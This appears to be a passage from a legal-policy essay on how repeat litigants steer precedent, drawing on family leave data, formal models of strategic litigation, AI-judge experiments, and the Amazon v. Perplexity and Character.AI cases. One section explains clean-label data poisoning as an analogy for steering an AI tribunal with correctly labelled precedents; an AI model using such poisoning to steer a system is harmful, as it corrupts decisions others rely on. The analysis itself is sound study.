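Most of the early appeals probably came from workers, since an employer that loses a motion before trial usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. In federal employment discrimination cases between 1987 and 2000, workers who appealed against a pretrial ruling got it reversed only 11% of the time, according to figures from Kevin Clermont and colleagues that Gertner quotes. If workers brought all the family leave appeals and did equally badly, employers would win 89%, slightly more than the 86% in Albiston's study. The 86% therefore can't confirm that employers settled strategically. It doesn't rule this out either,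 since the 11% may be so low because employers had settled the strong claims.

Appeal courts may also be reluctant to look closely. Richard Posner, also a judge, acknowledged in a 1990 case that crowded trial courts made appeal judges very unwilling to overturn summary judgments. Clermont and colleagues found that employers got rulings for workers reversed 42% of the time, so this reluctance did not help both sides equally.

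Many of the claims may have been bad. Gertner accepts that some discrimination claims are frivolous, and she says workers keep filing claims despite the odds because they believe the system is fair. A new law probably also attracts claims from people who misunderstand whom it covers.

Judges' politics may matter too. Gertner thinks a more conservative bench is part of the cause, although she saw similar outcomes from judges who considered themselves sympathetic to workers. A review of her later work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes caseload pressure as magnifying the effect of ideology. If so, a researcher could not neatly attribute part of the 86% to caseload and the rest to ideology.

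An individual employer may also have had little reason to play for rules. A favorable ruling helps every employer in the country, but the one that fought the case pays all the costs and gets only a small part of the benefit. A company with 60 employees might never face another family leave claim. It might still settle a strong claim because it expected to lose at trial, and fight a weak one because summary judgment was cheaper than paying the worker. Employers could therefore produce one-sided precedents without planning to. The property firm, with its thousands of agents, would have more reason to play for rules than many of these employers.

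### Workers' later success

Later figures are better for workers than we would expect if employers had succeeded in bending family leave law. According to Webber, workers who sue under the Act are nearly twice as likely to win as they would be under anti-discrimination laws. She cites an article by Katie Eyer that puts their success rate in pretrial rulings at about four times that of discrimination claimants, and their success rate at trial at about 60%. Eyer cites an article from 2004, so some of the data may be only a little later than Albiston's.

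Discrimination claimants win so rarely that other workers could win twice as often and still lose most of their cases. Webber quotes a study in which claimants won 15% of federal employment cases between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51% of other cases.

Workers' 60% success rate at trial is also compatible with employers winning 86% of appellate opinions, because judges throw out many of the weak claims before trial. The earlier calculation, in which claimants won only 25% of decided cases, did not include this stage. Juries also give no reasons for their verdicts, so a worker can win at trial without adding anything to the law.

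Fortune's *More Employees Are Suing Over Family Care — and Winning* (2016) reports an even higher figure from the Center for WorkLife Law, a research centre at a California law school. Claimants won about 70% of cases about family responsibilities, more than twice the rate in other employment cases. These cases cover more than claims under the Act, and 67% of them were about pregnancy discrimination. The centre estimated that they cost employers $477 million from 2006 to 2015, but that total leaves out confidential settlements. If Albiston is right, many of the strongest claims would have ended in such settlements.

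Webber considers three explanations for workers' greater success under the Act. Judges may find family leave less politically controversial than discrimination. They may also unconsciously resist a claim for leave less than an accusation of prejudice. And the Act may do more to weaken the traditional idea that a good employee is always available for work. Each explanation depends partly on the Act resembling a neutral benefit, like the minimum wage, more than a protection for particular groups.

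Workers do much better under family leave law than under discrimination law, which is hard to explain by repeat play alone because large employers are repeat players under both. The difference is probably due partly to what a worker has to prove. A worker whose employer refused her leave can point to a written entitlement to twelve weeks, while a discrimination claimant usually has to prove a motive. If the same is true of disputes between AI agents, a repeat player would have less room to influence the interpretation of a limit of two contacts a month than of a ban on "undue pressure".

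### Looking for the missing cases

Each explanation for the 86% predicts something different about the disputes that left no opinion, although several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What the researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Employers settle the strong claims | Settled claims have better facts than decided ones |
| Judges mostly write up employers' wins | Workers do much better in unwritten rulings than in written ones |
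| Most claims are weak | Claims have poor facts whether the parties settled them or a judge decided them |
| Judges lean towards employers | Similar claims do better before some judges than others, unless all the judges lean the same way |

Researchers can use court files to study rulings that have no written opinion. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases in a 1990 article that Albiston cites. Settled claims are harder to study because the terms are often secret and the researcher has to judge the strength of a claim that no court assessed. The figures from Webber and the Center for WorkLife Law measure how often workers won, but not how far settlements changed the rules.

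A tribunal for AI agents could in principle keep better records. If software drafted the opinions, writing up every ruling, including the refusals, would cost very little. That would remove the main reason Gertner gives for the gap. (She wants human judges to write decisions that show what counts as discrimination as well as what doesn't.) The tribunal could also record every complaint, the evidence filed with it and the amount of any settlement, so that outsiders could check whether a firm was paying off the strong claims.

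## A mathematical model of steering a court that learns from its cases

A mathematical model avoids the problem of hidden settlements that Albiston faced, because whoever builds it decides what each party wants and how each court rules. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) model a lower court that learns the law from a higher court's past rulings, much as a program learns to sort pictures from labelled examples. They work out how far someone who chooses the cases can influence what the lower court learns. In their model, a precedent's value depends on how many later disputes it changes, whereas the earlier arithmetic assumed it was worth 100 to the property firm.

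### A high court, a lower court and a litigator

Each case is a point x representing its facts. The high court uses a fixed rule, f*, to label every case it hears with one of two outcomes. The lower court sees the labelled cases, Sₕ, but not f*, and applies a learning procedure, A, to produce a rule f that agrees with all of them. Every new ruling from the high court updates f.

The litigator has a goal, g, which is the rule it would like the lower court to apply. It knows both f* and A. It picks some cases, the high court labels them, and the labelled cases, Sₗ, join the precedents. The litigator picks them to

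minimise E[1{g(x) ≠ f(x)}] for x drawn from D, where f = A(Sₕ ∪ Sₗ).

D describes how often each kind of dispute comes up among those the litigator cares about. The term 1{g(x) ≠ f(x)} equals 1 when the two rules disagree about a case and 0 when they agree. The litigator wants to minimize how often the lower court decides future disputes differently than the litigator would. The litigator can't change f* or lie about the facts, and gains nothing from winning the case itself. It usually has to choose from a finite pool of disputes, since nobody can litigate a hypothetical one.

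### Moving the line from 0.5 to 0.695

The property firm's scale of pressure, which runs from a polite offer at 0 to a threat at 1, illustrates this. (The example is not from the paper.) Suppose the high court would permit any conduct below 0.5 and forbid the rest. It has decided two cases, permitting conduct at 0.1 and forbidding conduct at 0.9. The lower court is a "nearest-neighbour" learner, which decides each new case the same way as the most similar precedent. It therefore draws the line between permitted and forbidden conduct at 0.5, halfway between the two precedents, which happens to match the high court's own line.

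The firm now brings a case at 0.49 and wins. The lower court's line moves to the midpoint of 0.49 and 0.9, which is 0.695. The lower court then permits everything between 0.5 and 0.695, although the high court would forbid all of it. If disputes are spread evenly along the scale, the lower court gets 19.5% of them wrong, even though the high court has decided every case correctly.

A householder with a case at 0.51 could undo this, because the high court would forbid the conduct and the line would return to 0.50. The firm pays her to settle because the ruling would cost it far more than her claim. The settlement step is also an addition, since Dutz and colleagues only model parties bringing cases. They mention a 2022 model by Jason Hartline and others in which parties choose between suing and settling, but those parties are not trying to influence future law.

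The table shows where the line would end up if, after the firm's win, the high court decided one householder's case.

| Pressure in the householder's case | Lower court's line after the ruling | Part of the scale the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.195 |
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.645 | 0.05 |
| 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

In the earlier arithmetic, the firm had most reason to settle the claims it was most likely to lose. Here the most harmful loss would be to a householder who only just wins, while losing the shocking cases would do the firm little harm. The borderline claim may also be cheap to settle, because the lower court would now reject a complaint about conduct at 0.51, and a householder who doesn't know the high court's views would think her case was weak.

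The firm can move the line only so far, because the high court permits nothing at or above 0.5. A forbidding precedent at 0.9 therefore keeps the line below 0.7, and one at 0.6 would keep it below 0.55. This means an early ruling against conduct just over the line protects householders much better than a ruling against something outrageous.

The firm also needs a dispute at 0.49. Human litigators often have to search for a suitable client, but a firm that controls thousands of agents could tell some of them to press exactly that hard and wait for a complaint. This is an inference, but if it is right, the finite pool of disputes would limit the litigator less.

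### How much the firm has to know

If the firm misjudged the high court and brought a case at 0.51, it would lose, and the line would drop to 0.305. The assumption that the litigator knows f* therefore matters.

Suppose the firm knows only that the high court's line is between 0.4 and 0.6, with every position equally likely. A case at 0.49 wins 55% of the time and leaves the lower court's line at 0.515 on average. A case at 0.4 is certain to win and moves the line to 0.65. The firm does better with the safer case, and still gets most of what it would have gained if it had known the high court's line exactly.

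But if the firm knows only the two precedents, and the high court's line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, any case it brings leaves the lower court's line at 0.5 on average. The firm can steer the lower court only if it knows more about the high court than the lower court does. Hylton's model of better-informed litigants suggests something similar. The firm would probably have this advantage over a new tribunal, because it would also have seen the disputes it settled.

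### Losing on purpose and planning ahead

Dutz and colleagues show that a litigator can gain from a case it is certain to lose. Suppose the lower court has no precedents and permits everything. A campaign group wants it to forbid all conduct above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the high court takes the opposite view and would forbid only conduct below 0.05. The group brings a case at 0.03, where it would prefer permission, and loses because the high court forbids the conduct. That ruling is now the lower court's only precedent, so the lower court forbids everything, which is what the group wants on 95% of the scale.

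This situation is contrived, and it doesn't help a firm that wants to do as it pleases. With a nearest-neighbour court, a new forbidding precedent can only widen the range of forbidden conduct. A loss therefore helps only a litigator that wants to forbid something, such as a firm that keeps its own agents fairly mild and wants to stop harsher competitors.

Such a firm can also do itself lasting damage by choosing one case at a time. Suppose it wants the line at 0.4, the high court's own line is at 0.3, and the lower court again starts by permitting everything. Any precedent that forbids conduct looks like an improvement, because the lower court would then be wrong, from the firm's point of view, on 40% of the scale instead of 60%. So the firm brings a case at 0.42 and loses, as it intended. But it can win permission only for conduct below 0.3, so the line can now never reach 0.36. If the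 firm had instead planned two cases together, at 0.25 and 0.55, the line would have landed on 0.4.

Choosing the best pair of cases each time can also fail. In another of the paper's examples, each case on its own makes the litigator worse off, but several together fully achieve its goal. An observer who checked whether each case had helped the litigator could therefore miss a successful plan.

The planning takes little computing. For the one-dimensional setting, Dutz and colleagues give a method that sorts the available disputes along the scale and works from left to right, recording the best result that ends at each one. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of disputes, so a firm with 1,000 disputes would need roughly a million steps. A one-shotter has only one dispute, so it has nothing to plan. The method needs the whole pool of disputes at the start, but real disputes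 arrive over months or years.

### Two cases are enough

Most disputes depend on more than one fact. In the paper's second setting, each case has d facts, and the lower court separates permitted from forbidden conduct with a straight boundary, which is a line when there are two facts and a plane when there are three. The court places the boundary as far as possible from the closest precedents on either side, and only those precedents affect where it goes. Computer scientists call this kind of learner a support vector machine.

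The paper's Theorem 4 states that, under certain conditions, a litigator who can bring any case needs only two to make the lower court adopt g exactly. The boundaries of g and f* must differ in direction by less than 90 degrees, so that the two rules broadly agree on what makes conduct worse. No precedent may lie on the boundary of g or in the region where g and f* disagree. If the two boundaries are parallel, the condition is instead that no precedent lies closer to the boundary of g than the distance between the two boundaries.

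Suppose the two facts are the pressure an agent applies and the householder's frailty, each from 0 to 1. (This example is also an addition.) The high court forbids conduct when the two add up to more than 1, so the agent must be gentler with frailer people. The firm wants a single limit on pressure, 0.5, regardless of frailty. It brings two cases about people whose frailty is 0.5. The agent pressed at 0.49 in one, which the high court permits, and at 0.51 in the other, which it forbids. The boundary that stays furthest from both cases is a pressure of 0.5 at every level of frailty. The lower court will now let an agent press at 0.45 on someone whose frailty is 0.95, although the high court would clearly forbid it.

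Both rulings were correct, and the firm needed to lose one of them for its plan to work. A single precedent forbidding mild pressure on a very frail person would have stopped the plan, because it would cover a case where the two rules give different results. The firm would have good reason to settle with that person, which would leave everyone like her without the protection of that precedent.

A litigator that must choose from existing disputes may not be able to reach its goal exactly. But at most d + 1 precedents determine the boundary, so it can search small combinations of cases for the best approximation.

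The high court may also have changed its mind since some of the precedents were set. In an extension of the model, it overturns old rulings only when no straight boundary would fit both them and a new ruling. It then discards as few as it can, and only ones it disagrees with. Under the same conditions as before, the litigator can get the unhelpful precedents overturned and teach the lower court g with at most 2d + 1 cases (Theorem 5). With three facts, that is at most seven cases, regardless of the number of unhelpful precedents.

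The lower court in the model knows immediately which precedents are no longer valid. Real lawyers have to check, and *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes the commercial services they use, in which teams of legal editors track how later decisions treat each case. A tribunal for AI agents would need a similar service, or its judges might keep following invalid precedents.

### Correct rulings as poisoned data

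A similar strategy in AI security is called a clean-label poisoning attack. The attacker adds correctly labelled examples to a system's training data, choosing them so that the system later gets a particular case wrong. Checking the labels won't reveal the attack because they are all correct. Dutz and colleagues point out that their litigator does much the same with precedents, but tries to shift the whole rule rather than cause one particular mistake.

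The analogy would be almost literal if a tribunal for AI agents trained its judges on past decisions. Appeals would be a poor defence against steering, because they correct wrong rulings and every ruling here is right. A reviewer would have to look for kinds of dispute that should be among the precedents but aren't.

Dutz and colleagues call their model highly stylized and warn that it may not tell us anything about American courts. Only one litigator brings cases in the model, which gives it a large advantage. In the example, the firm has to settle with every householder whose case lies just above 0.5, because a single refusal can undo almost all its gains. An association that knew the high court's views would need to fund only one case to do that.

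The high court in the model also gives a yes-or-no outcome without reasons. If it explained that it had permitted the conduct at 0.49 because the limit was 0.5, the lower court would know where the line was and the firm would gain nothing. Dutz and colleagues suggest adding explanations to the model. For now, the model fits a common-law court less well than a tribunal that issues bare verdicts, as the earlier version of Internet Court did. Reasons don't always help, though, since the "stray remarks" rule that Gertner criticised grew out of written opinions.

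### When choosing cases improves the law

The high court in this model applies the same rule to every party. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) studies a court that may bend the law to help a sympathetic party. In one example, an actor had a brief part in what she thought was an adventure film. The makers dubbed over her lines to insult Muhammad, and she received death threats. She sued YouTube to have the trailer removed, claiming copyright in her performance. The claim would normally have failed, but a panel ruled for her, and a larger panel of the same court later reversed the decision.

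In Shahshahani's model, each case has two relevant facts between 0 and 1, but the law can take account of only the first, x₁. The best rule the court can make draws the line at H = 1/2. When the court chooses a line r, its payoff is

U = −|r − H| + e·1{the right party wins this case}.

The first part is the loss from making a worse rule for the future, and e is how much the court cares about the present case. When the best rule would give the wrong result, the court departs from it if e is greater than |x₁ − 1/2|, and moves the line only as far as x₁.

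Shahshahani then adds a litigator who cares only about the rule. She sees one randomly chosen case and can either bring it or pass. If she passes, the next random case makes the law. On average, the line ends up 1/48 away from the best position without her and closer with her, however extreme her own views are. This is because she passes over cases in which sympathy would pull the line away from her preferred position, and the court can decide many of the cases she does bring without bending the law.

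The result changes when the litigator can pass on more cases. In a simpler version of the model, each case sets the line exactly at its own facts, so a random case puts the line 1/4 away from the best position on average. A litigator who can pass on any number of cases can wait for one that puts the line almost exactly where she wants it. Her choice therefore gives a better line than a random case does on average only if her preferred line is less than 1/4 from the best position.

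| Litigator's preferred line (the best is 0.5) | Effect of more passes | Compared with random cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | The law keeps improving | Always better |
| 0.75 | The law improves, then gets worse | Always better |
| 0.8 | The law improves, then gets worse | Worse once she has enough passes |

A property firm that wanted the tribunal to permit everything would prefer a line at 1. In the simpler model, one pass would not change the law on average. With two passes, the average distance from the best line would rise from 0.25 to about 0.27, and with unlimited passes it would approach 0.5.

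Shahshahani limits the number of passes because other people also want courts to hear their cases. A firm rich enough to pay those people to settle can in effect buy more passes, although the model doesn't include this. Wealth would then be harmless or even useful in a firm with moderate aims, but harmful in one with extreme aims. The firm could buy fewer passes if the tribunal could decide cases after the parties settled.

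### Whether AI judges would follow the precedents

The litigator in the model by Dutz and colleagues relies on a lower court that follows precedent faithfully, while the one in Shahshahani's model exploits a court that sympathy can sway. Experiments suggest that human judges and language models differ on both points.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked American federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the judges saw a precedent for or against the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges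 discussed the precedent and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy had no effect, the reverse of the result for the 31 human judges. The results for law students in the same experiment had been similar to the model's. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

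The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports another experiment, which Eric Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

If these results carry over to a tribunal for AI agents, its judges would be hard to sway with a sympathetic party but easy to steer with well-chosen precedents. A human judge who would draw the line at 0.5 herself and gives precedent only a tenth of the weight would move her line to about 0.52 after the firm's win at 0.49. A judge who gave precedent full weight would move it to 0.695.

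That contrast may be too strong, because the human experiments did not use binding precedents. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak. In the larger study *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent, but they used a "horizontal" precedent, meaning one from a court at the same level. Human judges might follow a higher court much more closely. These experiments also gave each judge one precedent on the question at hand, so they did not measure how far a judge would stretch a precedent at 0.49 to cover conduct at 0.6, which the firm's plan depends on.

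Other research casts doubt on how well language models can judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had several models take the qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber. Their answers were factually correct 72% of the time on average, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. Polish judges who read their work found serious errors in legal logic and procedure. Newer models may do better. Many such errors would make a judge harder for a firm to steer, because the firm could not predict how the judge would apply a precedent, but they would not help householders either.

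Posner also warned in his lecture that the reasons an AI judge gives may not be what led to its decision. Written reasons would then offer less protection against the case at 0.49, because the lower court would learn a stated rule that the high court did not apply. The same may be true of human judges, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggests, since the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants.

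## Two AI disputes: Amazon v. Perplexity fought, Garcia v. Character Technologies settled

In the model by Dutz and colleagues, a litigator that knows the high court's views can steer the law with a few well-chosen cases. Amazon had no such knowledge when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, and the case produced a precedent it did not want. Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit over a teenager's death before any appeals court had ruled. Human judges heard both cases in ordinary American courts, so we can only infer what they suggest about a tribunal that makes rules for AI agents.

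### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A shopper can ask the Assistant to find an item on Amazon, and it will navigate the site and buy the item from the shopper's account. The shopper is the agent's principal and Amazon is a non-principal, so Amazon, the wealthy company, is in the householder's position here.

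On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about its agent and told it to keep the agent out of Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later. Its core complaint was that Perplexity's Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon also argued that its customers would suffer, because the agent might miss the best price or fail to offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

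Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its income from advertising and upselling. The two companies were also business partners. The Decoder reports that, according to Perplexity's chief executive, the company had committed to spending "hundreds of millions" on Amazon's cloud services.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a protected computer without authorization, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant before trial when the claimant seems likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought the shoppers' permission for the Assistant to enter their accounts made no difference, because Amazon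 had not authorized the access.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that a small company broke the Act by continuing to access Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The ruling Facebook won helped Amazon ten years later.

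The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Two appeal judges paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Which computer talks to Amazon

On appeal, the parties argued about who "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant shops there. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* sets out the two positions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a shopper's address, and said that its own computers never entered Amazon's. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant around the site, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. One of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested at the hearing that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. "Much of this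 case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

The panel ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), describes how the Assistant works. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and loads pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then carries out the instructions.

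Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that the panel took this to mean a person, not an AI tool. That person was the shopper, whose browser was exchanging data with Amazon.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. The Act carries criminal penalties, and the judges thought a reading broad enough to cover Perplexity would be novel and could expose ordinary users to prosecution. They reached the same result under the California law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith as adding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of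 a nascent technology".

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel normally has to follow an earlier panel's precedent, so these judges could not simply discard *Power Ventures*. They didn't need to, because they asked whose access it was, while Chesney had asked whether Amazon authorized it.

The judges limited their ruling to the factual record in front of them and, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*, set no broader principles on agentic AI or on liability under other laws. There had been no trial, so they were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win.

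An agent with a different design might therefore get a different result. OpenAI's Operator, the agent in Kolt's examples, ran its web browser on OpenAI's computers instead of the user's. If such an agent shopped on Amazon, its developer's computers would communicate with Amazon directly, and the panel's main reason for its ruling would no longer apply. The two kinds of agent could look almost the same to a shopper. Companies that want the protection of the August ruling have a reason to run the browser on the customer's machine, whether or not that design is safer.

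### Amazon's second attempt

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relied more on contract law than on hacking law. In it, Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted.

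Perplexity asked a federal court in California to dismiss the new complaint. At the hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026). Around 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026), which does not mean that Amazon will win them.

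There is some evidence that Amazon chose facts outside the August ruling. The ruling depended on what Perplexity's servers did, and the accusation about those servers appears to challenge the record the judges relied on. A claim about employees could also fall outside the ruling, because a Perplexity employee is not a shopper using a browser at home.

The iPhone and iPad claims are more ambiguous. The Assistant may work differently on those devices, which would give Amazon a way to distinguish the ruling. But the claims may be new only because the product was new. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that Comet came out in summer 2025 and reached Apple's mobile devices about a year later. If so, Amazon could not have complained about that version when it first sued.

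Any losing party would look for facts that the court hadn't considered, but Amazon could afford to keep looking after the appeal, when many one-shotters would have had to stop. In the earlier example, suppose the property firm's lawyers can usually confine a bad precedent in this way, so that it costs 40 in later disputes instead of 100. The firm's expected cost of a trial falls from 210p − 100 to 150p − 100, and it now settles only when the householder's chance of winning is above about 0.71, instead of 0.5. More disputes get a ruling, and claimants win about 36% of those disputes instead of 25%, but each ruling against the firm protects later householders less.

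### Blocking an agent without a ruling

While rewriting its complaint, Amazon acted against another company's agent without going to court. Meta had just released Muse, an AI assistant that could shop on Amazon, and had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from it. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use, to which customers had agreed. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords.

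This was only ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling, but it was compatible with that ruling. The court had stopped Amazon from using an anti-hacking law in one set of circumstances, but had not obliged it to let agents into its store. Amazon's conditions of use contained its own general rule, which it could enforce with software unless someone sued. Galanter thought repeat players were good at telling which rules would change anything in practice. A platform that controls its own website can probably lose on more rules than most litigants can without much practical effect.

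A tribunal for AI agents would face the same difficulty. Even if it ruled that agents may contact a company on a customer's behalf, the company might design its systems to block them. The property firm would have less of this power over householders, because it wants to reach them and they could block it.

### Why a repeat player got a bad precedent

Amazon had plenty of money and could expect many more disputes with companies that make shopping agents. It fought a case it probably expected to win, and that expectation looked reasonable after Chesney's ruling. But the case led to the first appellate decision on how computer-access laws apply to AI agents, and that decision went against Amazon.

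One explanation is that Perplexity could also afford to fight. It hired Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm that filed a 96-page opening brief in April, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Perplexity also had a long-term interest in the rule, because if Amazon could use an anti-hacking law to exclude Perplexity's agent, so could every other online store. An individual who lost before Chesney might not have appealed, and other judges would then have had only Chesney's ruling to consult.

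Both companies may also have been too optimistic about winning, which in the earlier arithmetic is enough to send two parties with opposite stakes to trial. Such optimism is plausible because the appeal judges found "little to no existing caselaw" and a trial judge had just disagreed with them. Galanter expected repeat players to avoid suing partners they wanted to keep, so this lawsuit between a cloud provider and its customer is a partial exception.

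Amazon could also have given up the injunction after a difficult hearing, which would probably have left the appeal judges with nothing to decide. It may not have seen the risk, or it may have thought an early answer was worth having even if it lost.

One lost case, Amazon v. Perplexity, is weak evidence that repeat players can't shape the law on AI agents. People know about the dispute because the two companies didn't settle it. According to The Decoder, Amazon's chief executive had told investors that the company was "having conversations" with makers of shopping agents. Any private agreements from those conversations would have set no precedent.

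### Arguing for people outside the case

The ruling affected many people outside the case, including shoppers and anyone else who uses software to collect information from a website. In American appeals, outsiders can ask to file a brief as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court". Two groups did so in support of Perplexity in April 2026.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Northern California branch and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed one of the two briefs. The institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* summarises their argument. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, and often ask volunteers to give the tools access to their accounts. If the users' permission did not count, a platform might be able to use an anti-hacking law to stop this research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation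 (EFF), a digital rights group, filed the other brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), with four other organisations, including Mozilla, which makes its own browser.

These groups told the judges about consequences that neither company had much reason to emphasise. Perplexity, for instance, sells a browser and does not depend on investigative journalism. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, its lawyer Jake Karr called the ruling a win for user control "whatever you think of Perplexity or AI". The judges did worry about ordinary users, but Perplexity had made a similar argument, so it is unclear how much the briefs mattered.

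Shoppers could not safely rely on Perplexity to represent them either. In November 2026, users of Comet filed a class action accusing the company of collecting the full addresses of the web pages they visited, even after they had switched off a setting to prevent it. These users wanted much the same thing as Perplexity on whether Amazon could exclude the Assistant, but they opposed the company over what it could do with their browsing history.

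Friends of the court have little power over whether a ruling happens, because they cannot stop the parties from settling and normally cannot appeal. If Amazon and Perplexity had reached a deal in May, the briefs would have produced no precedent for journalists or anyone else. Organisations also choose which cases to join. A campaign for press freedom has an obvious interest in access to websites, but scattered householders who receive too many messages may have no group to write a brief for them. A tribunal could appoint an advocate for absent people instead of waiting for volunteers.

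### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it heavily for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She argued that the app was dangerous by design and that the company had failed to protect children from it.

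Setzer was the chatbot's user, so the case concerned a company's duties to the person its system served, whereas Amazon's dispute concerned a non-principal. The case is relevant here because the legal questions were new and the company had good reason to care about the answers. Character Technologies had millions of users, and any rule about what it owed one of them could apply to the rest.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product, which allowed Garcia to bring claims about defective design, such as a failure to check users' ages. She did not treat it as a product for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

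Conway was a trial judge ruling before trial, so other judges could cite her order but did not have to follow it. The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief urging immediate review of her decision on speech. No appeals court had taken up the question by January 2026, when court filings showed that Garcia, Character Technologies and Google had agreed in principle to settle. The companies reached similar agreements with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms.

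The settlement left several questions without an appellate answer in Garcia's case:

- whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces
- whether a chatbot app is a product for the purposes of liability for defects
- what the maker of a chatbot owes to a child who uses it
- whether a company that supplied technology or money to the maker can also be liable

A federal appeals court could have settled only some of these questions even if the case had continued. Liability for defective products is mostly a matter of state law, so Florida's courts would have had final authority over it. Other claimants can also raise the same questions. The parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Character Technologies could not settle their case. A company that wants to keep courts from developing the law therefore has to worry about its competitors'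 disputes too.

Garcia was also unlike the one-shotter in the arithmetic, who cares only about money. She spoke publicly about chatbots and children and testified to a US Senate committee in September 2025, but she still settled. By then Character Technologies had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so she may have felt she had already won part of what she wanted. The company changed its practice without a new rule, as happened with the welfare claims that Galanter described.

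### Other reasons to settle

The settlement alone does not show that Character Technologies wanted to avoid an unfavorable precedent, though it fits the theory that repeat players pay to do so. The company would have had good reasons to settle even if no later court could have cited the result. It faced a trial about a child's death before a jury that would probably sympathise with his mother, Garcia, as well as legal fees, bad publicity and the disclosure of internal documents. Garcia also had reasons to avoid years of appeals and a trial about her son's last months.

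The pattern of settlements is also weak evidence of whether Character Technologies was trying to shape precedent. It settled with several families at about the same time, which looks more like an attempt to end a crisis. But a company concerned with precedent would also have settled all of those claims if it thought they were all strong.

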